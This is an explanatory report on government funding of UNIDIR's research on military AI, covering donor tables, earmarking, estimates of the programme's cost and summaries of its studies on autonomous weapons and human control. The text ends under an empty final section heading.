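# Government funding of UNIDIR's work on military AI

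## UNIDIR, its technology programme and how both are paid for

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a UN body that studies weapons and ways of limiting them. It is based at the Palais des Nations in Geneva and had 77 full-time posts in 2025. Nearly all its money comes from voluntary contributions by governments and a few other donors, rather than from the dues that every UN member owes. Since November 2013, part of its research has dealt with military AI, meaning armed forces' use of artificial intelligence for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to decision support and weapons. The most contested use is in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

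The UN General Assembly founded UNIDIR in 1980 and approved its statute in 1984. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2015) describes the mandate as giving states fuller analysis of disarmament and security, helping all of them take an informed part in disarmament efforts, and doing objective, long-range research. The statute makes UNIDIR autonomous, with its own governing board. The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters (2026), which advises the Secretary-General, also serves as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees and in that role approves the Director's annual report to the General Assembly.

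Member states defended this arrangement in 2012 and 2013, when the UN Secretariat proposed merging the UN's research and training bodies. According to UNIDIR, autonomy lets its researchers take up questions that other UN offices might hesitate to confront, while keeping an insider's access to UN meetings. UNIDIR made this case in a report that also asked governments for more money. The question arose again under the UN80 Initiative, the Secretary-General's current efficiency drive. In the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the Director offers closer alignment with the Secretariat's Office for Disarmament Affairs, provided that UNIDIR keeps the autonomy set out in its statute.

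UNIDIR does not negotiate agreements. It supplies research, briefings and meetings to the states that do, and for military AI those states meet mainly in these forums:

- The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) considers how to regulate autonomous weapons. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States first convened the group in 2016, according to UNODA, the Office for Disarmament Affairs, and its latest mandate ran up to the Convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026.
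- The First Committee of the General Assembly handles disarmament and international security and meets every autumn. Delegations were already debating autonomous weapons there in 2016, as the United Nations' *Calling for Norms to Stymie Cyberattacks* records, and by 2025 a resolution on the military use of AI was on its way to the committee.
- Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea began. Its subject is military AI as a whole, weapons included. A summit took place in February 2026, after UNIDIR had held consultations for it in four regions.

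### Where the AI work sits

UNIDIR has moved its AI work from one programme to another twice. The first project, on the "weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies", began in November 2013 under "security and society", which covered security questions that also involved health, development or human rights. By 2017, when the project reached its third phase, UNIDIR listed it under "emerging security issues". The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2018) lists AI and autonomous weapons, cybersecurity, and outer space as the three parts of that programme.

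UNIDIR's work on military AI is now part of its Security and Technology Programme, which it launched in January 2019. The *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2019) lists three aims for the programme: to support international norms on responsible policy and practice, to improve states' understanding of digital risks, and to work out how arms control can adapt to new technology. UNIDIR assigned space security to its programme on weapons of mass destruction.

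Before it reorganised into standing programmes, UNIDIR raised most of its funds project by project. The Secretary-General had recommended a research agenda covering several years, and the Institute made the change partly so that donors could support a whole field of work over a longer period. Several states had agreed to provide such support by the time the 2019 report appeared.

Security and Technology is now the largest programme by staff, with 20.5 of the 77 posts in 2025. It covers AI in security and defence as well as cybersecurity, where its work includes training for diplomats, an annual conference and an online portal of national policies. In 2025 it also expanded its work on quantum computing. A government that funds the programme may therefore have wanted mainly to support its cybersecurity work.

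### The kinds of money

UNIDIR receives a yearly sum, called the subvention, from the UN's regular budget, which members' dues fund. In 2025 the subvention was $786,442. UNIDIR spent $400,626 of it on the Director and $317,956 on the Executive Officer, the senior manager for finance and administration. It spent another $17,023 on quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups and $42,592 on three events in countries outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. Voluntary contributions pay for all other staff, including every researcher on military AI, as UNIDIR (2025) explained in its report for 2024.

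The subvention was much smaller in 2020, at $276,200. The UN budget proposal for 2022 raised it to $645,600 to add a second senior post, the briefings and the events. The statute allows a subvention of up to half of the Institute's assured voluntary income. If all of the 2025 contributions count as assured, the ceiling that year was about $5.5 million, seven times the subvention UNIDIR received.

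Voluntary contributions differ in how far the donor restricts their use, a practice known as earmarking:

- **Unearmarked** money carries no restriction. The Director can spend it on any research programme, on running the Institute or on its reserves.
- **Softly earmarked** money must go to one programme, such as Security and Technology, whose staff then divide it among projects.
- **Tightly earmarked** money must go to one project or event. UNIDIR writes a proposal and a budget, the donor agrees to them, and if the work changes and costs less than planned the Institute may have to return the difference.

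Tight earmarks made up 44 per cent of donor revenue in 2025, soft earmarks 49 per cent and unearmarked gifts 7 per cent.

The agenda for UNIDIR's 2019 Innovations Dialogue, a conference on digital technologies and international security, shows both tight and soft earmarking (UNIDIR, 2019). It lists Germany, India, Qatar and Switzerland as sponsors of the conference (tight earmarking), and Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland as supporters of the Security and Technology Programme behind it (soft earmarking). The agenda gives no amounts. UNIDIR still raises money for single events. Its *Call for financial contributions* (2026) invited donors to support the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, planned for June 2026.

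UNIDIR deducts a "programme support" charge for overheads from each contribution, leaving the rest for research. The rate is 13 per cent for most donors and 7 per cent for the European Union and UN agencies. Applying these rates to all contributions for 2025, before refunds and excluding the subvention, gives about $1.38 million, close to the $1,379,948 that UNIDIR reports as revenue from the charge. The money paid for staff who prepare budgets, report to donors and look for new funds ($987,311), and for financial and other services from the UN Office at Geneva ($368,646). Because the charge comes out of contributions, it adds nothing to the Institute's total income.

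Under the International Public Sector Accounting Standards, which the UN follows in its financial statements, the full value of a multi-year funding agreement normally counts as revenue in the year the agreement becomes binding. If a government signs a binding contract in 2024 to give $100,000 a year from 2024 to 2026, all $300,000 normally counts as revenue for 2024. UNIDIR used to present its donors' gifts this way, which could mislead readers. For 2018 it reported revenue of $7.5 million and spending of only $3.1 million, but almost $4.4 million of that revenue came from two pledges for 2019 to 2021, from Norway and the Netherlands.

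Starting with its 2020 accounts, UNIDIR has recorded each instalment in the year for which the donor gives it. The contract in the example would now appear as $100,000 in each of three years. This makes it easier to compare a year's contributions with that year's work, but a donor's figures from before and after the change, such as those for 2018 and 2025, are not directly comparable.

### The accounts for 2025

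UNIDIR reported total revenue of $12.7 million for 2025, made up as follows.

| Source of revenue | Amount | Part of the "$12M" on UNIDIR's website? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions, less refunds | $11.07 million | Yes |
| Transfers from UN sources, including the subvention | $1.08 million | Yes |
| Investment income | $0.45 million | No |
| Other revenue | $0.12 million | No |
| **Total** | **$12.72 million** | |

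The first line is the $11.37 million that donors gave, minus $303,023 in refunds, nearly all of which went to the United States. The second line is the subvention plus about $298,000 from other parts of the UN, most of it from the Office for Disarmament Affairs.

UNIDIR's web page *Funding and support* gives a lower figure for 2025, $12 million in "donor income" from 44 donors. The two figures are compatible because donor income excludes miscellaneous revenue and interest on the Institute's reserves, which have no donor. Contributions and transfers together come to $12,151,694, which rounds to $12 million.

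The number of donors supports the same explanation. The list of contributions for 2025 has 40 entries for governments, the EU, companies and other outside bodies, and the transfers add four more, one of which is the UN regular budget. The total reaches 44 only if all of these are counted. The website's "donors" therefore include the UN itself, and its $12 million includes the subvention, which is not a voluntary gift. A better starting point for what governments chose to give is $11.07 million, though this still includes some money from the EU, companies and private organisations.

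The Institute spent $13.6 million in 2025, about $0.9 million more than its revenue, and covered the gap with funds carried over from earlier years under existing donor agreements. Some of the research published in 2025 therefore drew on money from before that year.

The annexes to the Director's report do not divide donors' money by programme. One table gives a single sum for each donor, covering everything the donor supported, whether AI, nuclear verification or small arms control. Another sorts the Institute's spending by type, such as salaries, contracts and travel. Only the staffing table is broken down by programme, and the number of posts is a poor guide to spending, because pay varies by grade and a large conference can be expensive without adding any posts. Even a full breakdown by programme would not separate AI from cybersecurity and quantum technology. Funding acknowledgements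 in UNIDIR's publications and on its project pages can link a government to military AI, but they do not show how much it paid.

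## Which governments paid for the programme, and how much

UNIDIR's donor tables do not divide contributions by programme, but each government's total shows the most it could have given to any one programme. The Netherlands gave $575,000 for 2025, so at most that much went to the Security and Technology Programme. Conference documents name some of the programme's supporters but not the amounts they gave, and UNIDIR's staffing tables allow a rough estimate of what the whole programme costs.

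### Contributions to the whole Institute

In 2014, the first full year of the project on increasingly autonomous technologies, 17 governments gave UNIDIR a total of $2.1 million. Norway and the Netherlands gave more than half of it. UNIDIR's list for 2014 shows money meant for that year, while its lists for 2017 and 2018 show pledges in the year they were signed. Amounts below are in thousands of dollars, and a dash means the donor is not listed.

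| Donor | 2014 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 155 | 1,151 | 1,138 |
| Norway | 716 | – | 3,161 |
| Netherlands | 395 | 318 | 1,200 |
| Switzerland | 277 | 210 | 462 |
| France | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Finland | 108 | 339 | 115 |
| Ireland | 66 | 114 | 74 |
| Russia | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sweden | – | 46 | 230 |
| Republic of Korea | 30 | – | – |
| China | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | – | – | 6 |
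| **All donors, less refunds** | **2,108** | **2,765** | **6,921** |

Canada, Italy, Spain, the United States and the EU appear in none of these lists. Germany was the largest donor by 2017, supplying about two-fifths of the total, according to UNIDIR. Much of the money listed for 2018 was for later years. According to UNIDIR's notes to the 2018 list, $1.14 million from Germany, $1.05 million from Norway and $400,000 from the Netherlands were for 2019, the year the Security and Technology Programme started. The three states therefore gave at least $2.6 million for the Institute's work in 2019.

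The next table starts in 2020, when UNIDIR began assigning each instalment to the year it was used. Neither table covers 2015, 2016 or 2019, though UNIDIR reported on 2019 in *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2020).

| Donor ($ thousand) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total 2020–25 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,285 | 1,981 | 1,448 | 3,603 | 3,423 | 1,967 | 13,706 | 345 |
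| European Union | 1,017 | 374 | 579 | 1,382 | 1,380 | 2,026 | 6,758 | 3,223 |
| Norway | 1,054 | 1,167 | 113 | 402 | 935 | 930 | 4,602 | 400 |
| United States | – | – | 1,026 | 1,183 | 1,796 | 150 | 4,154 | 100 |
| Switzerland | 207 | 531 | 491 | 910 | 791 | 953 | 3,882 | 86 |
| Netherlands | 518 | 440 | 575 | 609 | 575 | 575 | 3,292 | 300 |
| Canada | – | 81 | 94 | 389 | 948 | 752 | 2,264 | 254 |
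| United Kingdom | 329 | – | 185 | 86 | 873 | 388 | 1,861 | 191 |
| Ireland | 392 | 244 | 209 | 264 | 303 | 327 | 1,739 | – |
| Republic of Korea | 20 | 186 | 368 | 80 | 470 | 453 | 1,578 | 425 |
| Sweden | 380 | 274 | 264 | 180 | 227 | 183 | 1,508 | 183 |
| France | 196 | 160 | 255 | 300 | 311 | 201 | 1,423 | – |
| Italy | 85 | – | 22 | 110 | 100 | 920 | 1,238 | 699 |
| Finland | 224 | 229 | 197 | 151 | 217 | 167 | 1,185 | 110 |
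| Spain | 71 | 57 | – | 158 | – | 596 | 882 | – |
| Australia | 33 | 42 | 347 | – | 66 | 140 | 628 | 808 |
| Russia | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| China | 20 | – | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 125 | – |
| **All donors, less refunds** | **6,311** | **6,187** | **6,450** | **10,532** | **12,701** | **11,067** | **53,248** | **8,725** |

The rows for individual donors show contributions before refunds. In 2024 UNIDIR returned $377,243 to the EU and $84,185 to Australia.

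Over the six years, Germany gave about a quarter of all contributions, twice as much as the next largest donor, the EU. Germany's contribution fell by more than 40% between 2024 and 2025. All five permanent members of the Security Council have given money every year since 2022. Russia gives exactly $100,000 a year and China gives between $20,000 and $40,000, while the United States gave over $1 million in each of the first three years.

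The column for early 2026 is a poor guide to the full year, because UNIDIR often records a full year's instalment in the first quarter. By the end of March 2025, it had entered all of that year's money from the Republic of Korea, Italy and the Netherlands, but nothing from Germany, which later gave $1.97 million. Entries can also be reduced later. UNIDIR first showed $249,619 from the United States for 2025, but the final figure was $149,589. For the rest of 2026, UNIDIR expected more than $4 million on top of the $8.7 million in the table, mainly from regular donors such as France, Germany and Norway.

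### Pledges covering several years

Some of the sharpest changes in the table come when multi-year agreements start or end. Norway's 2018 pledge, worth $3.16 million, covered 2019 to 2021. When it ran out, only a smaller pledge of about $113,000 a year remained, and Norway's contribution for 2022 fell by 90 per cent. A new agreement for 2023 to 2025 was worth $1.2 million, or about $402,000 a year. Norway gave more than twice that amount in each of 2024 and 2025, so it must have made other grants as well.

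The Netherlands has been a steadier supporter, pledging $1.2 million for 2019 to 2021 ($400,000 a year) and $2.3 million for 2022 to 2025 ($575,000 a year). The $300,000 recorded in early 2026 is its first contribution since the second agreement ended.

The United States also provided support through a multi-year agreement, which UNIDIR (2023) valued at $3.7 million over four years in its report for 2022. A year later UNIDIR put the commitment at $5.2 million, with about $3 million still to come for 2024 and 2025. The United States gave $1.95 million for those two years, before deducting a refund. At least $1 million of the pledge therefore did not arrive on schedule, after Washington froze funding in early 2025.

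Most of UNIDIR's first group of multi-year agreements ended in 2021. UNIDIR then planned to stagger the end dates of new agreements so that no year would be badly short of confirmed money. It signed six multi-year agreements in 2023 and eight in 2024. A signed agreement makes it easier to hire researchers for longer, but it does not guarantee the money, as the American case shows.

### Governments named as supporters of the technology work

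UNIDIR reported in 2015 that it had secured funding for its early AI project until 2017, but the passage does not include the amount or the donor. The 2014 donor list shows who was funding the Institute at the time. However, UNIDIR was also working on nuclear weapons, small arms, space and cybersecurity, so the list does not show which donors supported research on autonomous weapons.

The agenda for the 2019 Innovations Dialogue is more specific, because it credits Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland with supporting the Security and Technology Programme itself. These four countries were also among the Institute's largest donors. According to UNIDIR's list for 2020, they gave the Institute $3.1 million that year, almost half of all contributions. In 2025 they gave $4.4 million, or about 40 per cent. The agenda shows that they backed the programme in 2019, but not that they favoured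 it over UNIDIR's other work or that they still fund it.

The agenda also lists India and Qatar as sponsors of the conference itself. India has been an occasional, small donor to the Institute, giving $15,000 in 2017, $30,000 in 2024 and $15,000 in 2025. Qatar appears in none of the annual lists behind the tables above, though these leave out 2019, the year of the conference.

UNIDIR states a purpose for a few of the transfers it receives from the UN. The Office for Disarmament Affairs gave it $63,000 in 2017, $66,175 in 2018 and $106,940 in 2020, earmarked at least partly for advice to groups of governmental experts. UNIDIR does not name the groups in the notes. One could have been the GGE on LAWS, but in those years UNIDIR also advised expert groups on cybersecurity and surplus ammunition. The money came from another part of the UN rather than directly from a government, and there is no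 sound basis for counting it as funding for military AI.

The grant agreements for tightly earmarked work would settle most of these questions, but the Director's reports do not reproduce them.

### An estimate of the programme's cost

Security and Technology had 20.5 of UNIDIR's 77 posts in 2025, or 26.6 per cent. Applying that share to the Institute's total spending of $13.62 million gives an approximate cost of $3.6 million for the programme.

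This calculation treats the central posts, such as the Director and the finance and communications staff, as a separate unit with its own costs. An alternative is to spread them over the programmes they serve. Leaving out the 11.5 central posts gives the programme 20.5 of the remaining 65.5, or 31.3 per cent, and raises the estimate to $4.3 million. The same steps give these results for earlier years:

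| Year | Programme posts | All posts | UNIDIR spending | Estimate, central posts separate | Estimate, central posts spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.5 | 41 | $7.3 million | $1.7 million | $2.2 million |
| 2023 | 10.5 | 58 | $10.0 million | $1.8 million | $2.2 million |
| 2024 | 18.5 | 71 | $13.5 million | $3.5 million | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | 20.5 | 77 | $13.6 million | $3.6 million | $4.3 million |

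The last two columns are estimates, not reported budgets. They are based on two assumptions: that an average post costs the same in every programme, and that spending on travel, events and outside contracts rises in line with staff numbers. The first assumption probably makes the estimates too low. In 2025, 22 per cent of the programme's posts were in the junior research and support grades, against 41 per cent in UNIDIR's other programmes and projects, so its average salary was probably higher.

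The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Salaries and expert contracts made up about two-thirds of UNIDIR's spending in 2025, and the rest may not be proportional to staff numbers. That year the technology programme held a conference with more than 500 people in Geneva, and the project on how people leave armed groups, which had only 7.5 posts, ran eight surveys with over 6,700 respondents.

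UNIDIR reported that central and overhead costs made up 12 per cent of its spending in 2024, which leaves about $11.9 million for direct work. If that amount is divided by share of non-central posts, the technology programme's direct cost would be $3.6 million, close to the lower estimate for 2024. The higher estimate is better read as the programme's direct cost plus its share of the cost of running the Institute.

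Two central posts, Deputy Director and New York Liaison Officer, were vacant in 2025. Excluding them raises the lower estimate by only about $0.1 million and leaves the higher one unchanged.

These estimates include cybersecurity and quantum technology. If military AI took one-third of the programme's resources in 2025, it cost roughly $1.2 million to $1.4 million, and if it took two-thirds, it cost roughly $2.4 million to $2.8 million. UNIDIR publishes nothing that indicates which fraction is more accurate, so these figures show only the scale.

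Donors may not have paid for the programme in proportion to their total gifts, because rules on foreign aid give some governments a reason to prefer other work. From 2024, donors could count 36 per cent of an unearmarked contribution to UNIDIR as official development assistance, the OECD's measure of aid, but 100 per cent of a contribution to the conventional arms programme or the project on leaving armed groups. In 2021, UNIDIR lost some expected agreements because the Institute-wide rate, then 27 per cent, was too low for donors using aid budgets. A development ministry may therefore give UNIDIR a large sum without funding any of its work on AI.

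The timing of the programme's growth does not show who funded it either. Its staff rose from 10.5 posts in 2023 to 18.5 in 2024, and in the same period Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Republic of Korea all gave substantially more to the Institute. But UNIDIR ended 2023 with unspent donor money for use in 2024 and 2025. Germany gave $3.6 million in 2023, and some of that could have paid for the expansion. It may instead have gone to the project on leaving armed groups or the second phase of UNIDIR's work on the Middle East, both of which began in 2023.

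### What the EU, Korean and Spanish money may have paid for

The EU is the clearest example of a large donor whose money often went to other projects. It has funded UNIDIR's project on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. UNIDIR's notes for 2020 to 2022 describe the EU's payments as parts of a single $3.2 million contribution, which counted as revenue only as a project delivered the agreed goods or services. The notes do not name the project.

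The Middle East project also provides a test of the staffing method. It had five posts in 2023, which implies a cost of $0.9 million to $1.0 million. UNIDIR expected its spending on grants to fall by about $800,000 in 2024 because it was taking over the project's administration from the United Nations Office for Project Services, which handles contracts for other UN bodies. So roughly $800,000 of the project's costs had been passing through that agency. The two figures are close enough to give the method some support, though one small project is a weak test.

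In 2025 the Middle East project again had five posts and cost an estimated $0.9 million to $1.0 million, while the EU gave $2.0 million. Unless the project had large expenses apart from staff, about half of the EU's money either went to other work or was kept for later. Some could have gone to technology, but it could just as easily have gone to UNIDIR's work on small arms and biological weapons. The EU's $3.2 million for early 2026 is more than it gave in any full year from 2020 to 2025, and the donor table does not list its purpose.

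The Republic of Korea's contribution rose from $80,000 in 2023 to $470,000 in 2024, the year it hosted the second REAIM summit. Korea may well fund work on military AI, but this increase is poor evidence for it. Korea had already given $186,000 in 2021 and $368,000 in 2022, before the first summit, so 2023 was a dip in a rising series. It also gave more than $420,000 in each of the two years after it was host.

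The timing fits better for Spain, which gave nothing in 2024 and $595,556 in 2025, when UNIDIR was holding regional consultations for the summit that Spain hosted in February 2026. Only $160,000 of that sum was in the accounts by the end of March 2025. Spain made no contribution in the first quarter of 2026. One would expect this pattern if Spain had paid for summit preparations, but the accounts list no purpose for the money, and Spain had supported UNIDIR on and off since at least 2020.

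Other donors' contributions show that a sudden increase is weak evidence of a link to hosting a REAIM summit. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in 2023 and gave $608,900 that year, only $33,900 more than its usual instalment. Italy has hosted none of the three summits, but its contribution rose from $100,000 in 2024 to $920,408 in 2025, a larger increase than Korea's or Spain's.

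## The research and dialogues that the money supported

UNIDIR's publications and events show what donors got for their money on military AI, which its accounts do not. UNIDIR (2023) listed 25 publications on autonomous weapons and military AI since 2014. Nine came out in the five years before the Security and Technology Programme began, and 16 in the programme's first five years. The list leaves out *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a 2021 report on bias.

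Several of these publications name the programme's supporters. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2019 primer by Kostopoulos, credits Norway and the three other governments credited in that year's Innovations Dialogue agenda. Two reports from 2021 credit the same four governments and Microsoft. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) credits the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft. It no longer lists Norway, whose largest pledge ended in 2021.

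### Early papers on autonomous weapons

UNIDIR's first AI project, on the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies, started shortly before governments held their first expert meetings on the subject in 2014. According to UNIDIR, the main aim was to help policymakers make informed decisions. The first phase, which ran until January 2015, covered "meaningful human control", ethics and social values, autonomous weapons at sea, and how to frame the international talks.

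People who call for meaningful human control want a person to have a real say in the use of force. UNIDIR's 2014 paper examined what the phrase could mean, how well it worked as a basis for discussion and what the alternatives were. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) reported that most participants agreed control had to mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment, but that states were still struggling to define it.

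UNIDIR itself came to rely on newer work. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarised the Institute's findings for the GGE on LAWS. Its section on the human role cites five UNIDIR publications, but not the 2014 paper on meaningful human control.

UNIDIR's paper on ethics separates the legal question of whether armed forces may use a weapon from the moral question of whether they should. Autonomous weapons may threaten human dignity, but there could be a moral obligation to use one that would reduce overall harm.

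The second phase ran from February 2015 to January 2017 and was meant to involve companies, scientists and academics from outside the usual diplomatic circle. One result was a 2016 paper on accidents, at a time when much of the debate concerned who would be responsible when a machine selected and attacked a target. UNIDIR examined failures that nobody intended, such as those caused by hidden interactions between parts of a system. Backup systems may not solve the problem, because they can add complexity or lead operators to trust the machine too much. UNIDIR therefore suggested that pairing a human with a machine would not be enough to prevent unintended harm.

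A 2017 primer discussed how to define autonomous weapons, which mattered because some states wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons and leave partly autonomous ones to other rules. UNIDIR found that a definition could start from a weapon's technology, the human's role or the tasks the machine performs alone. It suggested that states could combine these approaches by first identifying the human's role, then the tasks where autonomy might call that role into question, and finally the technical features to require or avoid.

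### Three studies of control and reliability

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study is an infographic with a few pages of explanation. It pictures a military operation as an iceberg, with the attack at the visible tip and the decisions that led to it below the surface. UNIDIR's *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), the Spanish edition, sets out these stages, from the base upwards:

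1. Political leaders decide that a military intervention is necessary and set its aims.
2. Strategic commanders turn those aims into military objectives, permitted types of target and rules of engagement.
3. Operational commanders and their staff check and approve targets, choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. Tactical planners work out details such as the timing of the attack and how fragments from a munition will spread.
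5. Forces carry out the mission. They find the target, confirm its identity, track it, attack and assess the result.

The infographic pairs each stage with its legal requirements. For example, political authorities may set a number of civilian casualties above which commanders need special approval. Below that number, the law still requires commanders to weigh the expected civilian losses against the expected military advantage.

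The main argument is that people shape the use of force long before anyone activates a weapon, so a debate about who activates it is too narrow. The infographic's legal notes make it difficult for a government to use this argument to defend a weapon that handles the last stage alone. Circumstances can change while forces are tracking a target, and they may then have to reassess whether the attack is legal or call it off. Earlier human decisions cannot replace those checks. The framework covers only targeting operations, including those at short notice, not self-defence or direct contact between enemy forces.

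Control of this kind depends on knowing what a weapon is likely to do, which is the subject of Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*. UNIDIR announced it in *Mystery Machines* on 22 September 2020. The GGE on LAWS was meeting in Geneva that week, according to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*.

A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow why it does so. According to Spazian and colleagues, the study found that both qualities vary with the user and the surroundings. A weapon might be predictable to a trained operator in open desert but not to a new operator in a crowded city.

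Armed forces need predictability and understandability at several points in a weapon's life. Before the weapon is used, legal reviewers have to work out how it could fail and what the effects would be. After an attack, investigators have to establish why it behaved as it did and whether its users could reasonably have anticipated the effects. The study found that developing standards for measuring predictability and understandability was still an unsolved technical problem. A treaty that required weapons to be "sufficiently predictable" would therefore be hard to enforce without an agreed test.

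*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) examines bad data as one cause of unpredictable behaviour in autonomous systems. Such a system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. These conditions are hard to meet in war, where sensors may miss things, an enemy may feed them false information, and the battlefield may look nothing like the test site. Failures are therefore certain to happen eventually, but nobody can predict what they will be.

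This creates a legal problem. If tests gave no sign of a particular fault, it seems unreasonable to blame a commander for ignoring it, but then possibly nobody is responsible for the damage. Yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail somehow, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to expect harm. In that case, commanders could have to answer for faults they had no means of identifying. Holland Michel did not think existing tests could resolve this and called for a major overhaul of how armed forces test such systems.

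UNIDIR (2021) quotes him as saying that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique because their failures are wide-ranging, inevitable and unforeseeable. The difference may be one of degree, since complex conventional weapons can also fail in unforeseen ways.

### The tabletop exercises

Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR asked technical, military and legal experts to apply the iceberg framework to specific attacks. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) report in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* that 198 experts from 75 countries took part in six regional exercises. In the Director's report for 2021, UNIDIR instead counts five exercises, 200 experts and more than 80 countries. That report covers only 2021, which could explain the missing exercise but not the additional countries. *Table-Top Exercises* is more detailed,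 but its appendix names only 71 countries, including the United States, Russia and India but not China or Israel.

After a pilot, UNIDIR limited the exercises to the tip of the iceberg, so that the experts had more time for each step. They considered four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside, whether its location was known and how great the risk to civilians was. For each step of the attack, experts chose among four levels of control:

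- **Full direct control:** the operator does everything and the system has no autonomy.
- **Human in the loop:** the system performs the task but needs a person to approve specific actions.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in.
- **Human off the loop:** the system acts without supervision.

Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful and legal experts what was permissible. Their preferences varied by step.

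| Step | What the experts preferred |
|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | Most open to autonomy. Technical and military experts leaned towards on or off the loop. Legal experts preferred in the loop where the risk to civilians was higher. |
| Make final checks | Where civilian risk was higher, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while the others also accepted in the loop. Where it was lower, all groups accepted looser control. |
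| Attack | Strictest control in most scenarios. Where the target's location was known and civilian risk was low or absent, views were split almost equally among all four options. |
| Assess the result | The widest spread. Technical and legal experts leaned towards direct control or in the loop, while military experts were divided among the three options with some autonomy. |

The experts did not reach a consensus, but most chose options that kept a person involved without requiring full direct control. Legal experts thought approving or vetoing a machine's actions could be enough in some circumstances, provided the operator could always communicate with the weapon.

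Military experts disagreed about what should happen when communication fails. Some saw the ability to keep operating as a major advantage of autonomy, while others worried that a commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing or be able to intervene. This is a serious difficulty for any rule based on supervision, because autonomy is especially useful when an enemy is jamming communications, which is also when a supervisor may be unable to stop an attack.

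Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that a weapon that performed every step without human control or supervision was not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. They thought autonomy in selected tasks might be acceptable, depending on the circumstances and on proper legal safeguards. The first conclusion is stronger than the results support. A few experts chose full autonomy, and none of the scenarios produced a clear case for prohibiting or permitting every degree of autonomy throughout an attack. UNIDIR had also designed the scoring to start discussions rather than to produce statistically significant data. In their summary for the GGE, Spazian and colleagues qualified the conclusion with "in all likelihood".

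The judgement about feasibility is also out of date. Technical experts described the AI of 2021 as brittle and poor at unfamiliar tasks, and UNIDIR told participants to assume only gradual progress over the next five to ten years. AI has since advanced much faster. The legal and military objections depend less on the assumption of gradual progress.

### From weapons to other military uses

The exercises left out software that helps commanders plan, although it can influence an attack without selecting or firing at anything. UNIDIR's *Modernizing Arms Control* (2020) had already asked whether states should regulate AI that supports military decisions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023) examined how AI could help with 18 military tasks other than selecting and attacking targets. This took the research beyond the mandate of the GGE on LAWS, where most of the UN's debate on military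 AI had taken place.

The Institute also began work on how states could govern these uses. A project on responsible AI in defence compared the principles different states had adopted. Another dealt with confidence-building measures, which states take to reduce mistrust. Puscas completed that project's first phase with a survey of the risks AI poses to international security, including misuse and the escalation of conflicts. The next phase was to consult governments and others on possible measures.

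UNIDIR continued to produce material for the GGE. *Human–Machine Interfaces* (2022) describes three ways of limiting an autonomous weapon: restricting the weapon itself, restricting where it operates, and letting a person monitor or override it during use. A good screen or control panel helps with the third, but UNIDIR found that training, working conditions and the complexity of the situation matter too. In 2023 the Institute published an updated comparison of the proposals that states had submitted to the GGE by the end of 2022. It covered 11 themes and included an annex of excerpts, so that delegations could see where they agreed without reading every proposal.

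UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain*, published in July 2025, discusses the benefits and risks of military AI together. It covers logistics, training, drones and cybersecurity, and accepts that responsible use could make armed forces more effective while reducing harm. The risks it describes include biased or poor data and systems whose workings people cannot understand, both of which Holland Michel had studied in autonomous weapons.

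### Conferences, training and online tools

UNIDIR's largest event on military AI was its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, in March 2025. UNIDIR counted more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online. That was about three in ten of the people who attended its events that year. The conference received more than 245 paper proposals from people of 53 nationalities.

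Earlier events were smaller. The 2021 Innovations Dialogue, on deepfakes, attracted just over 1,000 people. The 2022 dialogue covered AI's effects on peace and security, including its use in military operations and conflict prevention.

The Women in AI Fellowship received more than 250 applications from 90 states in 2025, an increase of 150 per cent, which implies roughly 100 applications the year before. The applications show demand for the fellowship but are little evidence of what fellows did afterwards.

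UNIDIR also runs the AI Policy Portal, an online guide to policies around the world. It reports usage only for this portal and its older Cyber Policy Portal combined, which had more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users in 2025. That is barely more than one view per user, so most visitors probably looked something up once and did not return. One visit may be enough, since a diplomat may need only one country's policy.

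UNIDIR's 2025 consultations for the REAIM summit took place in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. UNIDIR lists none in Asia for that year, although the Republic of Korea co-founded the summits and several of the world's largest armed forces are Asian. At the summit, UNIDIR launched a proposed framework for responsible behaviour by companies that work on military AI.

### Evidence that states used the work

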